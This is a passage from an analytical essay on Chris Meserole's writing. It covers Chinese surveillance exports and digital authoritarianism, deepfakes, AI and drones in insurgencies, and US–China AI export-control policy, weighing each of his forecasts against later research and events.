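According to the brief, at least 18 countries used Chinese surveillance systems, and at least 36 governments had held Chinese-led trainings on "new media" or "information management". Both figures come from a survey by Freedom House, an American organization that promotes democracy. Shahbaz (2018) summarized the survey in *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*.

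The survey covered 65 countries, so "at least" is right for the first number. The second number is shakier because Freedom House counted countries whose representatives had attended, and its examples include journalists and senior media staff as well as officials. A Thai editor's trip to Beijing doesn't show that Thailand's government wanted China's methods. Shahbaz acknowledged it isn't always clear what happens at these seminars. He noted that Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law much like China's the year after its officials attended one, but Vietnam is also a one-party state that may have already wanted such a law.

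*The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls* (Weber, 2019) traced the two countries' methods to 110 others. A country counted if it had done any one of several things, including buying equipment, attending training, and imitating laws or techniques. In 2022 Meserole said that China had sold surveillance technology to more than 80 countries. These figures and the earlier count of 18 measure different things, so they do not show a rising trend.

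### What the brief wanted democracies to do

Besides export controls, Polyakova and Meserole wanted the United States to designate governments as "digital authoritarian" if they routinely used mass surveillance without adequate safeguards, and then to impose heavy sanctions on companies that supplied those governments, including American and European ones. This list of governments could easily become as slow and biased as government lists of terrorists, especially when a friendly government belonged on it. The brief doesn't explain how to avoid this.

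The rest of the plan called for democracies to develop surveillance technology that improves security while protecting civil liberties, so that other countries could buy an alternative. Governments, companies and civil society would write a code of conduct covering the use of personal data and manipulation on social media, and schools would teach young people to judge what they read online. Offering an alternative is sensible because many governments have real crime to deal with, but a ruler who wants to track the opposition won't choose a system designed to prevent it.

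### The warning about deepfakes

In *The West is ill-prepared for the wave of "deep fakes"*, a 2018 essay for Foreign Policy, Meserole and Polyakova warned that AI would soon let anyone produce fake video too good to detect easily. In one common method, one program makes fakes while another tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. Because the first program is trained to fool a detector, its fakes are hard for other detectors to catch, so they called for research on AI and disinformation and for new ways of verifying content socially.

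The essay's forecast about access has come true, and by 2026 anyone with a phone can make a realistic video by typing a description. Its warning that disinformation might move to decentralized apps, where nobody can delete it, has been less accurate, because most people still use the big platforms. Its only example of a viral deepfake was celebrity pornography, so it offered little evidence on how much deepfakes would change politics.

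### Chinese strategy or local demand?

Six months after the brief, Jessica Chen Weiss (2020) challenged the idea that China exports authoritarianism. In *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*, she argued that selling surveillance systems is different from trying to remake other countries in China's image. She also argued that who buys the systems and how they use them depends more on local politics than on Chinese strategy.

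Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, pointed out that Saudi Arabia bought from American, British and Japanese companies as well as from Huawei. She cited research by Maria Repnikova that found China's trainings focused more on showing off its success than on teaching its methods. Local leaders often take what they want from China and refuse the rest. Tanzania admired China's control of social media, but its president suspended a big Chinese port project because he thought the terms were exploitative.

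Both sides used Ecuador as an example. For Polyakova and Meserole, it showed how technology built for China's political system could end up serving another country's intelligence services. Weiss noted that a new Ecuadorian government, which voters had elected despite the cameras, had since begun investigating abuses of the system.

Weiss didn't name the brief, and her argument applies to it less than its title suggests. The brief called China the "supplier of choice" for illiberal governments, which assumes that they already want to buy. It also proposed sanctions on suppliers in Europe and Israel, and mentioned in a note the ongoing debate over whether China wants to spread its ideology. The two views differ mainly in what they imply for policy. Restricting suppliers should help a lot if China's sales are the main cause. But if the main cause is local demand, buyers will look elsewhere,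 and supporting courts, journalists and fair elections in those countries may matter more.

Meserole's later testimony overstated the case for Chinese influence. He said China had helped to "normalize" Saudi surveillance, even though the Saudis used Israeli technology and American platforms. His main evidence was that Saudi officials said they had studied China's approach. That may be true, but by this reasoning almost any government's surveillance could count as Chinese influence.

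### What the trade data show

The best test so far is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), a study of who buys facial-recognition AI and from whom. Beraja, Kao and colleagues started with sources from an earlier Carnegie report, then searched company websites, news coverage and a financial database for more deals. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215.

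A raw count can't show whether China is unusually strong in surveillance or simply exports a lot of everything. The researchers therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics, and looked at how likely each pair of countries was to trade in each:

China's advantage = (China's AI trade − China's other advanced trade) − (other exporters' AI trade − their other advanced trade)

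The result was 47 percentage points after adjusting for distance and the size of each economy. The United States was second, more than 10 points behind, and no other exporter came close.

Compared with its other advanced exports, China's surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to autocracies and weak democracies than to strong democracies. The equivalent American gap was about zero. The Chinese estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a gap anywhere from about 2 to 42 points. Across all exporters, the extra demand from autocracies and weak democracies was only about three points.

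The averages for the 100 largest economies add something that the headline findings can hide:

| Average number of deals per buying country | Strong democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought about twice as much of this technology overall, partly because they are richer. Autocracies differ in where they buy it, and they buy more than their wealth and other imports would predict.

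The timing of imports is the best evidence for Weiss's argument. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. Their imports of other advanced technology from China didn't rise in the same way, and strong democracies showed no such pattern. Governments afraid of unrest seem to have sought out the technology themselves. The finding also supports the brief, because they bought from China in particular. The study doesn't show whether that is because Beijing promoted the sales or because Chinese companies already had a suitable product after years of supplying China's police.

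Beraja and colleagues also found that elections and other institutions got worse around the time of these purchases. The cameras may not be the cause, since a government that is already cracking down has more reason to buy them. Weiss had warned about this problem. The data depend on announced deals, and American companies might not announce sales to embarrassing customers. The main comparisons still held up when the researchers left the United States out.

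### The Geedge leak

The Chinese model includes internet censorship as well as facial recognition. In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of internal files appeared online, providing evidence that a company was exporting a system like the Great Firewall. The files came from Geedge Networks, which Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* describes as nominally private, and from a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), Geedge supplied censorship and surveillance systems to the governments of Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, and ran tests in Xinjiang and two other Chinese regions.

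The customer list undercuts one of the brief's predictions. Polyakova and Meserole expected poorer governments to prefer Russia's methods because filtering on the Chinese scale was too hard and expensive. Ethiopia and Myanmar are poor, but they could buy the filtering from a company that had already built it. Kazakhstan, another customer, was the brief's example of a country that copied SORM, so a government can evidently combine Russian interception with Chinese censorship. Myanmar is also a problem for Weiss, who had listed it among countries that were becoming more liberal, a year before its army seized power.

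The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* concludes from the files that Beijing is "systematically equipping foreign governments" with its model. The company's link to a state laboratory makes official support plausible. But it has only a handful of government customers and might simply be selling what it makes, and each of those governments had its own reasons to buy.

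The supply chain also extended beyond China. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025) includes an investigation that linked Geedge to European firms. One of them, Thales, replied that its product had nothing to do with the surveillance. Sanctions aimed only at Chinese companies would miss any such suppliers, which supports the brief's broader proposal.

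The files also suggest that China gets data as well as money from these sales. Geedge's staff managed the systems remotely from China, and Global Voices reports that the company shared data on its customers' internet users with students at the laboratory. Polyakova and Meserole had said in 2019 that China wanted both from its exports.

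## How did he expect AI to change war and great-power rivalry?

In 2018 Meserole published two essays on AI and war at Lawfare, a website about law and national security. The July essay is about governments fighting rebels, and the November essay is about the United States and China. Information is central to both, because a government needs to find out who the rebels are and a great power needs to know what its rival can do.

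### Insurgency as a contest for information

Meserole's *Wars of None* (2018) takes its premise from *Small Wars, Big Data*, a book by Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro. Insurgents can hide among civilians, so an army can't defeat them unless civilians say who and where they are. The government tries to persuade people to talk, and the insurgents try to keep them quiet. On this view, building a school and massacring villagers can both be attempts to influence what civilians reveal.

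Rebels can use mobile phones to coordinate attacks, but civilians can also use them to report rebels in secret. In Iraq, phones seem to have helped the government more. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, studied what happened when the country's largest phone company switched on new towers between 2004 and 2009. Bomb attacks fell sharply around towers that brought coverage to new areas, but not around those that only added capacity where phones already worked. In areas that gained coverage, violence fell by about 40 percent of its average level.

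The reason is less clear. Civilians could call in tips more safely, but American and Iraqi forces could also track phones and listen to calls. Meserole emphasized the tips. Shapiro and Weidmann couldn't test the two explanations directly because the intelligence records are secret. The difference matters for Meserole's argument because only tips depend on civilians' cooperation.

Meserole also pointed out that the Taliban and Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, attacked phone towers, which suggested that they thought phones helped the state. But Iraqi insurgents spared the phone network and even threatened companies that were slow to build towers, although phones were reducing the insurgents' attacks. So how rebels treat phone towers is a poor guide to who benefits from them.

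### Cheap weapons or total surveillance

Meserole described two possible futures. In one, AI weapons become cheap and widely available. The Islamic State was already using commercial drones in Iraq and Syria, and free software such as Google's TensorFlow could help such drones recognize objects. Rebels might then build autonomous weapons nearly as good as an army's for far less money. He thought this could shift the balance slightly towards rebels, and worried about what gunmen like those who attacked Mumbai in 2008 could do with a swarm of armed drones.

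In the other future, AI favors size and central control. A government with access to American or Chinese systems could use cameras and sensors to recognize and follow everyone, so it would hardly need informants. Meserole called this the "big brother" approach. It differs from winning "hearts and minds", which coaxes information out of civilians, and from "brute force", which coerces them. The essay's title refers to the possibility that such a government would know so much it would rarely need to fight.

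He expected some of both. AI would strengthen rebels in weak or failing countries and leave them less room everywhere else.

Meserole cited Xinjiang as one example of the surveillance future, but the mass detentions there show surveillance making brute force more efficient, not replacing it. He had criticized *Small Wars, Big Data* for giving too little attention to brute force, but his own account of "big brother" has the same problem.

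In *AI and Irregular Warfare* (2019), Egel, Robinson and colleagues expected AI to change irregular wars gradually. They argued that data would often be scarce or corrupted in poorly governed places, and that an army relying too heavily on AI there might get worse at spotting patterns. This supports Meserole's view that weak states wouldn't get the full benefit of surveillance, but casts doubt on his prediction that technology would "revolutionize insurgency".

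### Phones and violence in Africa

Research on Africa seems to contradict the findings from Iraq. Pierskalla and Hollenbach found in *Technology and Collective Action* (2013) that phone coverage made violent conflict more likely, and they argued that phones help armed groups cooperate. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometers across. According to Shapiro and Weidmann's summary, new coverage raised the chance of a recorded conflict event in a square the following year by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

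Both results could be right. In Iraq, the government and its American allies could act on a tip, while many African governments lack the means to do so. Shapiro and Siegel likewise argue in *Coordination and security* that phones help rebels coordinate but also help their opponents. If that explains the difference, the African result fits Meserole's forecast about weak states well.

The African data may also be misleading, because journalists hear about more attacks in places where people have phones. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared media reports with military records and found that better reporting partly explained the apparent effect of phones. The African data are consistent with this bias accounting for much of the result. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* found only a very small effect on reporting in Africa,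 but it measured how precisely reports dated each event, which can't show how many attacks went unreported. The effect of phones in Africa is probably smaller than it first appeared, so it gives Meserole only modest support.

### What rebels have done with drones

Armed groups have adopted drones quickly. ACLED, an organization that collects data on political violence, counted 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks in the past five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025).

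The best support for Meserole's forecast comes from the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. In September 2023 JNIM, an affiliate of al-Qaeda, dropped two bombs from a drone in Mali, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks. Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues report in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (2026) that drones costing a few hundred dollars have ended the control of the air that jets and helicopters once gave governments in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Governments have bought drones too, but the Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* finds that these haven't dramatically shifted the balance in their favor.

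The drones that spread from Ukraine to the Sahel differ somewhat from the weapons Meserole imagined, though. People fly most of them by remote control, so rebels have gained much of the advantage he predicted with little or no AI. Training may have mattered more than software. A spokesman for Mali's separatists told Reuters that Ukrainians had given them a 30-day course in 2023, but Ukraine denies supporting armed groups in the region. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* also describes AI as improving groups' existing tactics more than giving them new weapons.

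Colombia is harder to fit into the forecast. Its state is much stronger than Mali's, but The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) cites ACLED figures showing that drone attacks rose from one in 2023 to 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Colombia could still fit if it counts as a weak state because its government is weak in the areas where armed groups operate. But Meserole didn't define a weak state, and if the term covers every country where rebels do well, no outcome could prove the forecast wrong.

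Rebels fighting Myanmar's military government had an early lead in drones but then lost much of it. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rebels' rapid progress to commercial parts, freely available knowledge and improvised production. By July 2025 the army was quickly catching up, according to Deutsche Welle's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). Almost every major army battalion had jammers, and China had restricted exports of drones and other dual-use goods to Myanmar at the army's request. Deutsche Welle adds that rebels responded by buying parts instead of finished drones and looking for suppliers outside China.

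Meserole had expected great powers to help governments by giving them better surveillance. In Myanmar, China also helped the government by making it harder for rebels to buy weapons. This suggests that rebels may not keep an early advantage, even in such a fragile country.

### The security dilemma between great powers

Two great powers can drift towards war even when neither wants one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) asked whether AI would make this more likely. In a security dilemma, a country that is unsure about its rival's intentions and weapons builds up its own forces to be safe. The rival sees this as a sign of aggression and does the same, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. Each step may be reasonable, but both countries end up less secure.

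Meserole argued that AI adds two kinds of uncertainty. One is that nobody knows exactly how militaries will use it, partly because it is a technology they can build into tanks, submarines, command centers and supply systems, not a single weapon. He compared this to the 1930s, when the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanized artillery could do, but not how Germany would use them in battle.

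How powerful AI will become is even more uncertain. Its progress depends on algorithms, data and computing power. Meserole thought that all three had improved steadily enough to make short-term forecasts fairly reliable, but that a breakthrough could make any long-term forecast wrong. A country might therefore fear that its rival would gain a lead it could never close.

He suggested war games and public demonstrations to reduce uncertainty about how armies will use AI. He gave the example of a Chinese naval test with more than 50 drones. A demonstration replaces guesswork with facts, but it may also alarm a rival by proving that the threat is real.

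Uncertainty about AI's future power is harder to reduce. Companies develop most AI for civilian customers, and Meserole thought this had one advantage, because markets reveal some of what AI can do. He didn't explain this in detail, but a government can learn a lot from what foreign companies sell, who buys it and how well it works. It can learn much less about the work of a secret military laboratory. The argument has limits in 2026, since leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell.

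### Three options for the United States and China

Meserole compared three policies:

| Option | What the two countries would do | Main benefit | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Trade freely in commercial AI and set up joint bodies to monitor military uses | Less uncertainty about military capabilities | Neither trusts the other enough to depend on its technology |
| Full competition | Strictly control exports of AI hardware and software, and build up their own industries | Less dependence on each other | Splitting the supply chain costs too much, and each knows less about the other |
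| Partial cooperation | Control some exports and share information about the restricted technologies | Lower costs and limited dependence | The choice of what to restrict could be arbitrary |

He chose partial cooperation as the "least worst option". To make it less arbitrary, he suggested separating the use of AI from its production. The two countries could trade AI applications fairly freely but strictly limit exports of the hardware needed to produce them.

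This rule is simple, and machines are easier to stop at a border than software. But it has a drawback that Meserole didn't discuss. Computing power is one of the main things that determine how strong a country's AI will become, so restricting trade in hardware removes market information where uncertainty is greatest. The plan therefore depends on the proposed information-sharing channels to make up for this loss.

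### Is it an arms race?

Meserole called full competition an "A.I. arms race" and his own proposal a limited one. Paul Scharre, whose book *Army of None* Meserole had reviewed in "Wars of None", thinks the term is wrong. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also uses a standard definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending, often above 10 percent a year. By one estimate, the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

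The spending figure is old, and this part of the objection would fail if military AI budgets grew enough, but the comparison with electricity doesn't depend on the budget.

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is a better description, but he has different worries. Armies might automate more and more decisions to match each other's speed, until people could no longer control how a war escalated. They might also skip safety tests to get new systems into service first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

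Sharing information wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of speed. Two countries could know exactly how fast each other's weapons react and still feel forced to take people out of the decision. Meserole's plan addresses the fear of a rival's unknown capabilities, but Scharre shows that known capabilities can be dangerous too.

### From a rule to controls on chips

Meserole's later proposals were more specific about hardware. In their 2019 brief, Polyakova and Meserole suggested expanding controls on the advanced processors and sensors in China's surveillance systems, some of which only Western companies made. In his 2020 testimony, Meserole said the United States, the Netherlands and Japan should block sales to China of photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto chips. China couldn't yet make the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

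In 2018 he wanted controls to limit dependence without making war more likely, but in 2019 and 2020 he wanted them to make repression harder. The same controls can serve both purposes, but a government trying to stop repression has less reason to share information about them with China.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips, citing military uses and human rights abuses. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on chip-making equipment in 2023. That October the United States tightened its rules after Nvidia sold China chips designed to stay just within the 2022 limits.

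These measures closely resemble what Meserole had proposed, but there's no evidence that he caused them. According to the 2019 brief, the United States and Europe had already begun to restrict such exports.

American policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced worldwide limits on advanced chips, along with controls on the most powerful models that developers kept private. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, dropped the Biden plan in May, and agreed to allow H20 sales again in July. In December President Trump said China could buy the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, a condition that has little to do with whether the chip helps China produce AI. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. Meserole had warned in 2018 that partial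 controls could fail if governments applied them ad hoc.

His view that neither country could sustain full competition has held up better. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals needed for many high-tech products. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to suspend these controls and some American restrictions for a year.

### The wrong hardware and the problem of downloads

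Meserole was wrong about which hardware would matter most. His examples in 2018 were quantum computers and neuromorphic chips, which imitate how brain cells work, but the leading AI systems of 2026 came from huge numbers of graphics processors and similar conventional chips. The rule still holds because it applies to whatever hardware produces AI, and his 2020 proposal would have worked for conventional chips. But a government that followed his 2018 examples literally would have restricted the wrong hardware.

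Downloadable models are a bigger problem for the rule. The developer keeps the model when people use it through a website, but anyone who downloads it can modify it and use its output to train another, so they get a means of producing AI as well as a finished product. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released powerful downloadable models. Hardware controls still matter, because training a leading model and running it for millions of people both take many chips. Downloads help with the uncertainty Meserole worried about, since a rival government can test the model for itself.

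China's draft controls of October 2026 make a distinction similar to Meserole's between using AI and being able to produce it, but apply it to models as well as computing systems. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of some models overseas, though foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

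Governments have done much less to set up channels for sharing information, the other half of his plan. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both steps dealt with the dangers of AI in general, while Meserole had wanted the two countries to share information about the technologies they were restricting.
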